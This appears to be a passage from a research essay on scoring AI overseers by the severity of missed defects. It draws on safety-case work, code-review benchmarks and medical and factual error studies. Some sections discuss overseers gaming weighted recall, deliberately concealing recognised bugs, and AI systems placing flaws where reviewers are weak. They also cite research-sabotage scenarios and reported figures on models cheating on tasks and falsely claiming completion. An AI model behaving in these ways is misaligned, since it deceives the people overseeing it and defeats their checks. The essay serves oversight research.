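| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Groups without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Groups with failure clauses and partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did asking the judge for one overall grade. The results are good evidence against adding up many small criteria, but they don't show that a strict gate is better than a softer alternative. Points still add up across the groups, so a high score in one group can partly offset a low score in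 another. Even the best version was far less appropriate than the untrained model.

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria made no difference, but a weight of 3 is very low for this purpose. If a list has one critical criterion and 24 others with a weight of 1 each, the critical one needs a weight above 24 to outweigh the rest combined. The experiment didn't test steep weights, so it shows only that mild ones don't stop a model from making up for a critical failure by meeting other criteria.

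### From producers to overseers

Apart from Jia and colleagues' checker, these precedents all judge or train the producer of the work. The steps of a proof or the parts of a medical answer form a single piece of work, so one bad flaw can ruin the rest. An overseer's reviews are mostly separate, so if it misses a data-deleting command in one program, the bugs it caught in 99 other programs are still caught.

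The worst-miss rule therefore carries over better within an output than across outputs. Suppose a program contains ten typos and one command that erases a database. An overseer that reports only the typos has found 91% of the defects, but the program will still erase the database. Experimenters could score each output by its worst missed defect, then take the average or the CVaR over all outputs. This program would get a loss of 25. The scores in the running example would stay the same, because each output there has only one defect.

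The danger of gaming only partly applies here. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model could collect more reward by writing more steps, whereas an overseer can't add easy defects to the experimenters' list. But if developers train the overseer on weighted recall, it can still learn to look for the defects that earn the most points for the least effort. If a critical defect counts 25 times as much as a minor one, the overseer gains by neglecting critical defects whenever they take more than 25 times as much effort to find.

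A strict gate is also a poor training signal, because it can give the same reward to answers of different quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a version with a single all-or-nothing group. In about two thirds of cases, all the answers the model tried for a question got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from comparing them. An overseer in training could have the same problem. If A improved until it was as good as D, it would find seven more defects, one of them critical, and still fail the gate.

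## Should the worst missed defect decide the score?

Overseer D misses one critical defect out of 100 and nothing else. It has a lower weighted loss than overseer B, which misses 26 lesser defects, but a score set by the worst miss puts B first. The argument for that ranking has four premises:

1. A few defects carry most of the harm.
2. Some of that harm is irreversible.
3. The overseer may be the last check before the harm happens.
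4. Catching minor defects does nothing to reduce it.

On this argument, the worst miss should therefore dominate the score. The premises are true of only some uses of AI. Where they are true, they justify giving critical misses a weight far above the translation industry's 25, but they don't justify ignoring every other miss. An AI system may place its flaws where the overseer is weakest, which is a better reason to focus on the worst case.

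### How much of the harm a few defects carry

Software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into computer systems, seem to support the first premise. By November 13, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones in 2026, and attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). If only exploited flaws do damage, about one flaw in 70 does all of it. The count is more than double the total for all of 2025, and VulnCheck says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*).

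The exact share of published flaws that are exploited is uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, does not calculate it, partly because more organizations can now file records, which inflates only the published count. For the first eight months of 2026, it shows 57,883 published flaws and 674 newly listed as exploited. Google's researchers counted only 141 exploited flaws in the same months, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Dividing these two counts by the published total gives 1.2% and 0.2%, so the share is small either way.

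The small share of flaws that attackers exploit doesn't show how the harm is distributed, because a flaw counts the same whether it led to a brief intrusion or a national emergency. The other 98.6% aren't harmless either. Owners fixed some before anyone attacked, and attackers may not have reached others yet. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, so attackers may not use a flaw published in November until the following year.

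It is also hard to predict which flaws will do harm. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 flaws, of which 85 were critical and only one had already been exploited. At least 84 critical flaws had thus caused no known attack by then. The labels may still be right, since severity doesn't measure the likelihood of an attack. But if nobody knows which critical defect will cause a disaster, a score should count every critical miss, and the maximum counts only one.

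*There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while the number known to have been exploited rose 37%. An overseer could find thousands of the additional flaws without stopping many attacks.

In the running example, the usual weights of 1, 5 and 25 contradict the first premise, because the two critical defects account for only 23% of the total weight. They would need a weight of 85 each to account for half the harm, and 765 each to account for 90%. A weighted sum already acts like a gate in this example once a critical defect weighs more than 170, so someone who believes that critical defects carry 90% of the harm can set the weights to match and doesn't need a separate rule about the worst miss.

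### When average performance is enough

Whether harm is reversible matters because people can learn from mistakes they survive. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built a simplified version of the alignment problem around this idea. In what he calls the low-stakes setting, any small number of an AI system's decisions matters little, so people care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

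If these conditions hold, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case. The system may do badly for a while when it meets a new kind of problem, but developers can retrain it on the results before the losses become serious. This works only if the system can't corrupt its own training or quickly seize resources, since either would stop developers from correcting it.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use Christiano's definition, which has three quantities:

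- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards.
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions.

The goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, to stay within:

total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

Christiano's argument for this bound first compares the system's actual choice at each step with the choice a well-behaved system would have made, assuming good behavior from then on in both cases. The losses from the separate steps add up to exactly the total loss, because each decision starts from the position the previous one led to. Results from online learning, the study of systems that learn while in use, then show that this total grows no faster than the square root of T. The proof covers only convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions,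 which neural networks don't have, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

With ρ at 1, k at 10 and the constant at 1, the bound works out as follows:

| Decisions | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The total keeps growing, but the average falls towards zero. An overseer that reviews code for a well-backed-up internal tool is in roughly this position. If it misses a bug, somebody restores yesterday's version and adds the bug to the overseer's training data. Weighted recall or average loss is a good score for that overseer.

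Retraining can't remove errors that the training signal never catches. Buhl and colleagues allow for these by adding ρ × ε × T to the bound, where ε is the rate of such errors. If ε is 1%, the limit per decision in this example stays at or above 0.01 however long the system runs. An overseer with a permanent blind spot would have the same problem.

### When one decision can be catastrophic

If a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, and the bound is larger still. The bound then guarantees nothing, because it holds even if the system loses everything on its first decision. If a company loses its only copy of its customer data, retraining the overseer afterwards won't recover it.

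Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument that an AI company could safely use an AI research agent in an offline data center that is regularly reset. The agent might try to sabotage research by faking data or hiding bugs. The argument depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, it takes about 10 bad actions. That is tolerable if Z is 50. But if Z is 1 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad action is over 99.99%. An average error rate is therefore enough to judge safety only when Z is large.

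They admit that two of their four main claims fail when a few errors can cause great harm: that the system's error rate is tolerable, and that retraining will keep it from rising. But they suggest that people may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, which would leave only inconsequential errors uncaught. Overseer A is an example of the opposite, and plain recall doesn't distinguish the two cases.

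Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put the difference in mathematical terms. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Most learning theory adds up a system's gains and losses, and is satisfied if the average loss per decision goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of getting through each decision without a catastrophe:

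chance of avoiding catastrophe = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

A system with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 decisions. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total chance of catastrophe, not the average chance per decision, to go to zero.

This is a good argument against averaging, but a weaker one against adding. When the chances of catastrophe are small, their sum is almost the same as the chance of at least one catastrophe. Over 100 decisions with a 0.01% risk each, the sum is 1% and the exact chance is 0.995%. Plaut and colleagues' own guarantee works for sums as well as products.

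The guarantee also depends on help from a mentor. The original paper proves that, in general, a system must either keep consulting the mentor or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. It can avoid both if the mentor's behavior is learnable and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the system act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. An overseer could likewise pass unfamiliar work to a human expert. If the expert catches the defect, experimenters shouldn't count it as a critical miss, though they should count the expert's time.

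### Two numbers instead of one

In 2016, Christiano proposed a model for the dangerous cases, which he called learning with catastrophes. In this model, a catastrophe is an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. During training, the developers can show a judge any record of the system's behavior, real or invented, and ask whether the behavior is catastrophic. Once the system is in use, it can't consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

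The model uses two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the system earns if there isn't one. An overseer's results could take the same form, with one column for the chance of missing a critical defect and another for its performance on everything else.

The judge should mark a record as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation plausible enough that people had a right to expect the system to handle it. This restriction is also useful for tests of overseers, because an overseer shouldn't fail for missing a planted defect that it couldn't have found with the information it was given. The judge also has to recognize a catastrophe, which gets harder when a capable AI system can take a disastrous action that looks harmless. Christiano thought the judge should be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training.

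Two years later he argued more broadly for worst-case guarantees. He said that good average performance on the training data isn't enough for a powerful system, because the system might fail irreversibly in a new situation or by rare bad luck. But he didn't think developers could prevent every failure or needed to. He worried most about "malign" failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, and less about "benign" ones, in which it is merely confused.

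An AI overseer that misses a bug because it doesn't recognize it has failed benignly, but recognizing the bug and deliberately not reporting it is a malign failure, which is alarming even if the bug is trivial. A score based on the worst missed defect would still rate an overseer highly if it concealed only trivial bugs. Severity weights don't measure why an overseer failed to report a defect, so experimenters have to investigate the reason to detect deliberate silence.

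The worst miss in a test is also only a lower limit on how badly the overseer can do. Developers can search for failures with adversarial training, in which an opponent looks for inputs that make the system fail and the developers train the system on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes an attempt in which people used a special tool to find text about injuries that got past a filter meant to block it. Christiano worries that some failures will remain after this kind of training because real life is far more complicated than any search.

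### Later checks and minor catches

Many overseers have other checks after them. Tests, backups, gradual releases and human reviewers can catch what an overseer misses, and software companies can often fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. These later checks can change which overseer is better.

Leaving false alarms aside, B beats A only if a critical miss counts for more than ten minor ones. Suppose a critical defect weighs 25 and a minor one weighs 1, but a later check catches 60% of the critical defects that reach it and none of the others. A critical miss by the overseer then has an expected weight of 10, and A and B tie. If the later check catches every class of defect equally well, the ratios between the weights don't change and B stays ahead.

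A second reviewer may have the same blind spots as the first. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI research agents with the same training or internal parameters are likely to make correlated mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues also describe a case where the harm could plausibly be irreversible and no later check would catch the error. In this case, AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe and combine their results into an overall assessment. If that assessment is too optimistic, a developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error, but here the next experiment is deploying the system.

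The premise about minor catches is true almost by definition, since correcting a typo doesn't stop a program from deleting a database. Occasionally a minor catch does help, as when an odd variable name leads a reviewer to a serious bug nearby. But minor reports can also make things worse by taking up attention. In October 2026 the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, began taking reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public and reserved their private process for high and critical ones, so that the two groups no longer competed for the same attention. Cornelißen reports that over 90% of the submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

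### If the weights measure harm

If the severity weights are correct, a defect with a weight of 25 does 25 times as much expected harm as one with a weight of 1. The expected loss per output is then the expected harm, which is what the user of an overseer wants to minimize. Scoring by the worst missed defect alone discards most of the information in that calculation, including how often each kind of defect occurs and how many the overseer misses.

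The frequency of critical defects can by itself reverse the ranking of A and B. With the usual weights, A's expected loss is 0.14 from minor and major defects plus 25 times the frequency of critical ones. B's is 0.34, all from minor and major defects. If critical defects occur in fewer than one output in 125, A has the lower expected loss. Scoring by the worst missed defect would rank B first even if critical defects occurred in only one output in a million.

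This objection is correct but incomplete. Irreversibility doesn't answer it, because a large enough weight can represent permanent harm. But a company that has lost its only database can't lose it again, so the chance of at least one disaster matters more than the number of critical misses. Suppose that in use, as in the test, A misses every critical defect and D misses half. If one critical defect comes up, the chance of disaster is 100% with A and 50% with D. If five come up, it is 100% with A and 97% with D. Scoring by the maximum, which rates A and D the same, is therefore a reasonable approximation when critical defects are common but a poor one when they are rare.

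The objection depends on having the right weights, and some harms are very hard to weight. Few people would say how many misspelled comments are as bad as a death. A gate makes that comparison unnecessary, because catching minor defects can't make up for missing a critical one. But no overseer catches everything, so somebody still has to decide what chance of a critical miss is tolerable and how much to spend on reducing it. Agreeing on that limit may be easier than agreeing on weights, which is a good practical reason for a gate.

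People may also accept weights in principle without trusting anyone's numbers. Uncertainty about a weight is mostly a reason to raise it. If a critical miss is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times as bad as a minor one, its expected weight is 505, high enough to make the weighted sum act like a gate in the running example. Someone who won't estimate even a range can compare the number of critical misses first, then break ties by major misses and then by minor ones. B then ranks first with no critical misses, D second with one, and A last with two. Like the maximum, this method needs only the order of the severity classes, but it also distinguishes A from D.

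### Flaws placed where the overseer is weak

Expected harm also depends on how often each kind of defect occurs, and an AI system may be able to change that. Suppose critical defects come in ten equally common types, and an overseer always catches nine of them and never the tenth. It catches 90% of critical defects on average. But a system trying to get a defect past the overseer will use the tenth type every time, and the overseer will catch none.

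The appropriate score is then the expected loss when the AI system chooses the most damaging type:

worst-type loss = the largest value of (weight × miss rate) over all types of defect

Treating each severity class as one type, the overseers compare as follows:

| | Average loss per output | Worst-type loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0.64 | 25 |
| Overseer B | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Overseer D | 0.25 | 12.5 |

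This is a kind of maximum, but it follows from expected harm instead of replacing it. It uses miss rates, so it separates D from A, which the highest severity missed does not. It also shows that a little strategic behavior can change a decision. D is better than B if defects occur at the test's frequencies. If the AI system chooses the worst type of defect in just 0.75% of outputs, and the rest follow the test's frequencies, they tie. Above that share, B is better.

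An AI system's errors can collect in reviewers' blind spots even if it isn't plotting anything. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a system to produce work that reviewers approve of removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they don't. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The paper's example is an AI agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is about.

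It is unclear how much errors gather where reviewers are weak. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures are signs of dishonest work, but evaluators caught that work, so the figures don't show that errors gather where reviewers are weak. Still, because B and D tie at 0.75%, even a modest tendency for errors to gather there would justify a score based on the worst type.

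A test can reveal that an overseer is bad at catching a type of defect only if it includes defects of that type. B caught both critical defects, but two defects can't represent every way of causing a disaster.

### Damage in many small steps

A worst-miss score also fails when the damage comes from many small errors. Christiano warned that the low-stakes setting can still be very dangerous. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would have to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still go badly wrong without any single decision looking like the one that mattered.

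Suppose the 100 outputs in the running example are all analyses for one safety assessment, and each minor defect that gets through makes an AI system look 1% safer. A misses four minor defects, which together overstate the system's safety by about 4%. B misses 24, which overstate it by 27% when compounded. The errors accumulate because they all overstate safety, as they might if one AI model made them all or was biased toward a particular conclusion. If some overstated safety and others understated it at random, they would mostly cancel out.

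The highest severity missed would be 1 whether an overseer let through one of these errors or all 80. Weighted loss grows with each miss, but it adds the errors as if they were unrelated, so it can understate their combined effect. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own safety argument. Their checks are for false claims in a paper and may not catch a series of statements that are true but slightly misleading.

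Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which no individual study is defective. Each study in a safety assessment may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but if the studies share an assumption, they provide much less evidence together than they seem to. If experimenters list such a combination as a critical reference defect, they have to show the overseer all the studies together, because an overseer that sees only one at a time cannot find it.

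## What severity-aware scoring has shown in practice

Severity weights are useful only if they can change which overseer people would choose, and in code review they mostly haven't. AI reviewers tend to find severe defects more often than minor ones, so weighting raises their scores but leaves their ranking much the same. Severity matters more when researchers score the AI systems that produce the work, because two models can make the same number of errors but differ several-fold in how many are severe. Those studies show what an overseer has to catch, without measuring how well it would catch it.

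### Recall by severity in code review

In *CR-BENCH*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took real bugs from open-source Python projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that pull request. Developers had merged all of these pull requests, so any human review had missed the bugs or let them through. The agents found high-severity bugs more often than medium- or low-severity ones.

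The second version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2*, gives exact figures for four models on 174 bugs. Each model reviewed the code in a single pass and also with self-reflection, in which it rereads its own review and looks for bugs it missed. These are the results with self-reflection, averaged over three AI judges. The last column applies weights of 1, 5 and 25 to the three classes:

| Model | Low (13 bugs) | Medium (105) | High (56) | Recall | Weighted recall |
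|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 31% | 26% | 49% | 33.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 27% | 46% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 20% | 24% | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8% | 13% | 16% | 13.4% | 15.1% |

Weighting by severity raises every score, because each overseer does better on more severe defects, but the order stays the same, with or without the four single-pass reviewers. If only high-severity bugs count, just one pair of the eight swaps places, and that swap depends on one judge's verdict on one bug.

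Weighting by severity changes the size of the gaps between reviewers but not their ranking. GPT-5-mini has a recall of 23.4% in a single pass, compared with 21.6% for Gemma with self-reflection. The weights increase GPT-5-mini's lead from about 2 points to more than 9. Severity might therefore matter to someone deciding whether the better reviewer is worth a higher price.

The advantage on severe bugs is clear only for the two GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.2 with self-reflection, the gap between high and medium severity is 19 points, with a margin of error of about 16. The agents' instructions to look for actual bugs and ignore style may explain part of the gap. An AI model assigned the severity labels after seeing how developers had fixed each bug.

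Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, used a larger collection called MCR-Bench, which has 2,269 review tasks in five programming languages. Each comes from a pull request that went through several rounds of comments and revisions. Seven models reviewed them, and the defects fall into six classes:

| Severity | Share of defects | Average recall | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
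|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 22.3% | 40.5% | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Minor | 24.5% | 40.4% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Normal | 29.7% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Major | 20.2% | 51.6% | 67.1% | 59.6% |
| Blocker | 2.3% | 42.2% | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| Critical | 0.9% | 52.3% | 66.1% | 66.7% |

Recall is generally higher for severe defects, but an exception is blockers, which stop development or testing until somebody fixes them. GPT-5.2 found blockers less often than trivial defects. Zheng and colleagues group blockers with the severe defects that models find more easily, but the averages don't support that grouping.

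When trivial and minor defects in MCR-Bench weigh 1, normal, major and blocker defects weigh 5, and critical ones weigh 25, every model's recall rises by between 1 and 5 points, and the order of the seven models doesn't change. Claude Haiku 4.5 goes from 60% to 62% and GPT-5.2 from 53% to 55%. GPT-5.2 found slightly more of the critical defects than Claude Haiku 4.5, but a critical defect would have to weigh almost 4,000 times as much as a minor one for GPT-5.2 to rank higher. The benchmark has only about 50 critical defects, so GPT-5.2's 0.6-point advantage on them amounts to less than one defect, and it would be unwise to choose a reviewer on that basis.

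CR-Bench consists of bugs that human reviewers missed, whereas MCR-Bench includes only defects that reviewers raised and excludes pull requests that later turned out to have introduced bugs. The models tested on MCR-Bench could also read the earlier discussion. Zheng and colleagues suggest that severe defects are easier to find partly because they leave clearer signals in reviewers' discussions and later revisions. An overseer working alone wouldn't have those signals. CR-Bench is therefore the better guide to whether an AI overseer adds anything to human review. Even the best agents missed about half of its high-severity bugs.

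These results also do not rule out overseers that do worse on severe defects, as TreeReview did with research papers. Recall by severity does not measure whether a reviewer recognizes how serious its findings are, and in translation both experts and AI models often rated major errors as minor.

### The price of finding more bugs

The first version of CR-Bench warned that pressing an agent to find more bugs makes its reviews noisier. Pereira and colleagues sorted comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, which is close to what a false alarm means here. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the number of useful comments for each noisy one:

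| Agent | Recall | Useful comments | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, self-reflection | 32.8% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, self-reflection | 27.6% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

The self-reflection instructions told the agent that it had probably missed important bugs and should keep an issue when in doubt. These figures and the reported precision give a rough estimate of how many noisy comments came with each extra bug found. GPT-5.2 found 10 more bugs and made about 160 more noisy comments, or about 16 per bug. GPT-5-mini found 16 more bugs, with about 35 more noisy comments per bug. If a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a critical defect has a weight of 25, catching one more critical defect outweighs 16 extra false alarms but not 35.

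In the second version, *CR-Bench-v2*, self-reflection instead raised both recall and the share of useful comments for all four models. The same AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored reviews in both versions. Its figures for GPT-5.2 in a single pass barely differ (84% useful in the first version and 82% in the second), but with self-reflection they rose from 66% in the first version to 90% in the second. Something evidently changed in how the agents wrote the longer reviews or how the judge handled them. For GPT-5.2, the improvement held for all three judges under stricter and more lenient instructions, so the newer result seems more reliable. Self-reflection could still increase the number of false alarms, because an agent that writes many more comments can raise more false alarms even if a larger share of its comments is useful.

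The bigger problem is that the judges barely agree on what counts as noise. For GPT-5-mini with self-reflection, GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of the comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 41.7% useful. In a batch of 1,000 comments, that means either 25 false alarms or 583. The judges' recall figures for the same agent were much closer, between 28% and 37%. Three expert developers also disagreed when they sorted 60 comments into the same three groups, with pairs of them agreeing on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Any score that penalizes false alarms depends heavily on who decides what a false alarm is, so experimenters should compare overseers only under the same judge.

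### Potential harm in medical advice

Medicine has a more developed severity score, though researchers have used it mainly on systems that give advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, based 100 cases on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed things a doctor might plausibly do, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9:

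- At 9, leaving the action out could cause severe harm.
- At 1, taking the action could cause severe harm.
- Scores closer to 5 mean milder harm, and those from 4 to 6 count as uncertain.

The same scale covers both bad advice and missing advice. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops one class. This keeps one unusually harsh rater from skewing the results, but it makes severe harm look rarer than a majority vote would.

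The July 2026 version of the paper, whose figures differ from earlier versions, concentrates on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The main score is an F1 that weights severe errors more than moderate ones, and moderate errors more than mild ones. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Weighted recall was worse than weighted precision for nearly every model, so leaving out necessary actions was a bigger problem than recommending harmful ones.

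Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that always recommends doing nothing, and found that it could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system was safer than that, and the best cut the risk by more than 90%. A simple error count would not have shown this, because a missed urgent test counts the same as missed routine counseling.

Leading language models already get near-perfect scores on the usual tests of medical knowledge, so these tests can no longer distinguish the best models. They also never measured whether a plan left something out. The omission figure should be read with some caution, because the AI grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the missing actions were also counseling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have supplied without being told.

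Two further experiments in the paper are closer to oversight. In the first, 101 general physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their scores, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had given them. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their own answers and the AI's. So an overseer's correct report can fail to prevent harm if the person who receives it doesn't act on it.

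In the second experiment, AI models revised their own advice or that of other models. Revising helped only when the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than models reviewing work from their own company, probably because they shared fewer blind spots. The reviewers rewrote the advice instead of reporting defects, so the scores measure the quality of the final advice, not how many defects each reviewer found.

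### The same number of errors, but more severe ones

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested whether a model's error rate hides differences in how severe its errors are. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The questions covered eight subjects, including law, biology and finance, at five levels of difficulty. AI judges rated each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case).

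Wang summarizes each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a depends on the total number of errors, and b is the slope. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. If b is 0.5, they become about three times rarer, so a lower b means a larger share of the errors are severe.

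In the main result, which uses human scoring, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. With AI judges alone, the count was 31. The human figure is hard to check. Wang describes a study in which three experts rated 519 answers from 15 models, but that is about 35 answers per model, too few to fit a reliable slope. The paper also mentions 186,521 answers with human scores, but the appendix it cites for them contains only results from AI judges.

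The 31 pairs are easier to check, but only three of them compare models whose slopes were fitted with the same severity cutoff. The formula assumes that the slope is the same at every severity. In these data it isn't, so Wang fitted each model's slope only to errors above a cutoff, which varied by model. The cutoff was 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which includes every error, and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, which includes only the worst few percent.

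DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B are the paper's main example, because both were wrong about 59% of the time and their slopes were far apart. Recalculating the slopes from Wang's own counts, with the same cutoff for both models, removes most of the difference:

| Cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 for both | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 for both | 1.19 | 1.18 |
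| 2.5 for both | 0.93 | 1.12 |

The remaining difference at 2.5 is small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek's lower slope should mean it makes severe errors more often, but the two models made errors rated 3 or higher at almost the same rate (4,261 and 4,260 per million questions), and DeepSeek made fewer errors rated 2.5 or higher.

The slope also misses a pair of models that do seem to differ. Gemma-3-4B made 5,323 errors and Llama 4 Maverick made 5,327. Gemma had 371 errors rated 3 or higher, while Maverick had only 107 rated 2.5 or higher, so Gemma made at least three times as many severe errors. Yet their slopes are too close for the pair to count among the 31. This comparison is also uncertain, because the second AI judge often failed on answers from small models like Gemma-3-4B.

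Wang's basic claim, that error rates hide differences in severity, holds despite these problems. With a common cutoff for all models, between 22 and 38 pairs still had clearly different slopes at cutoffs from 1.5 to 2.5, though only two did at 3.0. Counting the errors rated 3 or higher gives better evidence. Among models with similar error rates, 58 pairs differed significantly in that count after correction for multiple comparisons. The count therefore reveals differences in severity better than the slope does. Both findings probably apply to overseers too, for whom the equivalent of the count is recall on each severity class.

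### ERRORQUAKE's failed checks

Wang set several pass marks in advance and reported the failures openly:

| Check | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on easy questions predicts which models make most severe errors on hard ones | Rank correlation of at least 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Predicted number of severe errors is within 1.5 times the real number | 65% of models | 19% of models |
| Ranking stays the same with fewer severity levels | Rank correlation above 0.85 | 0.43 with seven levels, 0.16 with five |
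| Ranking stays the same after correcting for harsh judges | Rank correlation above 0.85 | 0.847 |
| Slopes are stable on half of the data | Variation below 0.15 | 0.143 (pass) |

The most damaging failure came from merging the nine severity levels into five, which left almost nothing of the original ranking. Wang concludes that people should always use all nine levels, but in a pilot study a human rater could reliably tell only six of them apart, so the ranking depends on distinctions that people struggle to make. Researchers who score overseers can run a similar check by merging two neighboring classes, such as minor and major, and seeing whether the same overseer still comes first.

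The human ratings were fairly consistent. Reliability (where 1 is perfect) was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of three. It was only 0.55 for the average of two AI judges, which were often too harsh. In a manual check of 340 answers that the judges had rated 2.0, about a third deserved 0.5 or less. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that a person rated 2.5 or higher, but only 18% of the answers they flagged deserved it. This harshness inflates the number of severe errors and can distort comparisons if the judges are harsher on some models than others. In the manual check, the share of overly harsh ratings ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the model being judged.

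The failed predictions matter because severe errors are rare, so it would be convenient to estimate their number from common ones. Wang fitted each model's slope to its errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of errors rated 3 or higher on hard questions. The prediction was within 1.5 times the real number for only 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but errors of every severity were more common on hard questions, and this increase could not be predicted from the easy ones. Estimating an overseer's critical misses from its minor ones could easily fail in the same way, and the estimate would probably be too low if critical defects are harder to spot.

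Severe errors may also be different in kind. In the study of 519 answers, raters classed 71% of the mildest errors as failures to recall a fact and none as fabrications. They classed 39% of the most severe errors as fabrications and 14% as failures of recall. This result is partly circular, because the scale reserves its top two levels for fabrication. That rule also means the scale doesn't measure how much harm an error would do in a specified use. For example, an invented book title in a pub quiz scores 4, while a wrong dose in a prescription might score only 2 or 3.

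The measured relationship between model size and error severity depends on the cutoff. Among models that use all their parameters for every answer, larger ones seemed to make relatively more severe errors, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. With a fixed cutoff of 1.5, the correlation reversed to +0.84. Wang argues that both correlations are real, because larger models make fewer small slips but a larger fraction of their errors are catastrophic fabrications. However, after allowing for differences in error rate, the original correlation shrank to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

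### From the producer's errors to the overseer's misses

Only the code-review studies measure overseers' misses by severity, and their largest set of critical defects has about 50. The studies of producers measure how often defects of each severity occur. Expected loss also depends on that frequency, so the same overseer can be adequate for one AI system and dangerous for another.

Suppose an overseer has 50% recall on severe errors (those rated 3 or higher), whichever model made them. It would miss about 186 of Gemma-3-4B's severe errors but at most 54 of Llama 4 Maverick's, although the two models made almost the same number of errors in total. Anyone who replaces the model being overseen should therefore recalculate the expected loss, even if the overseer stays the same.

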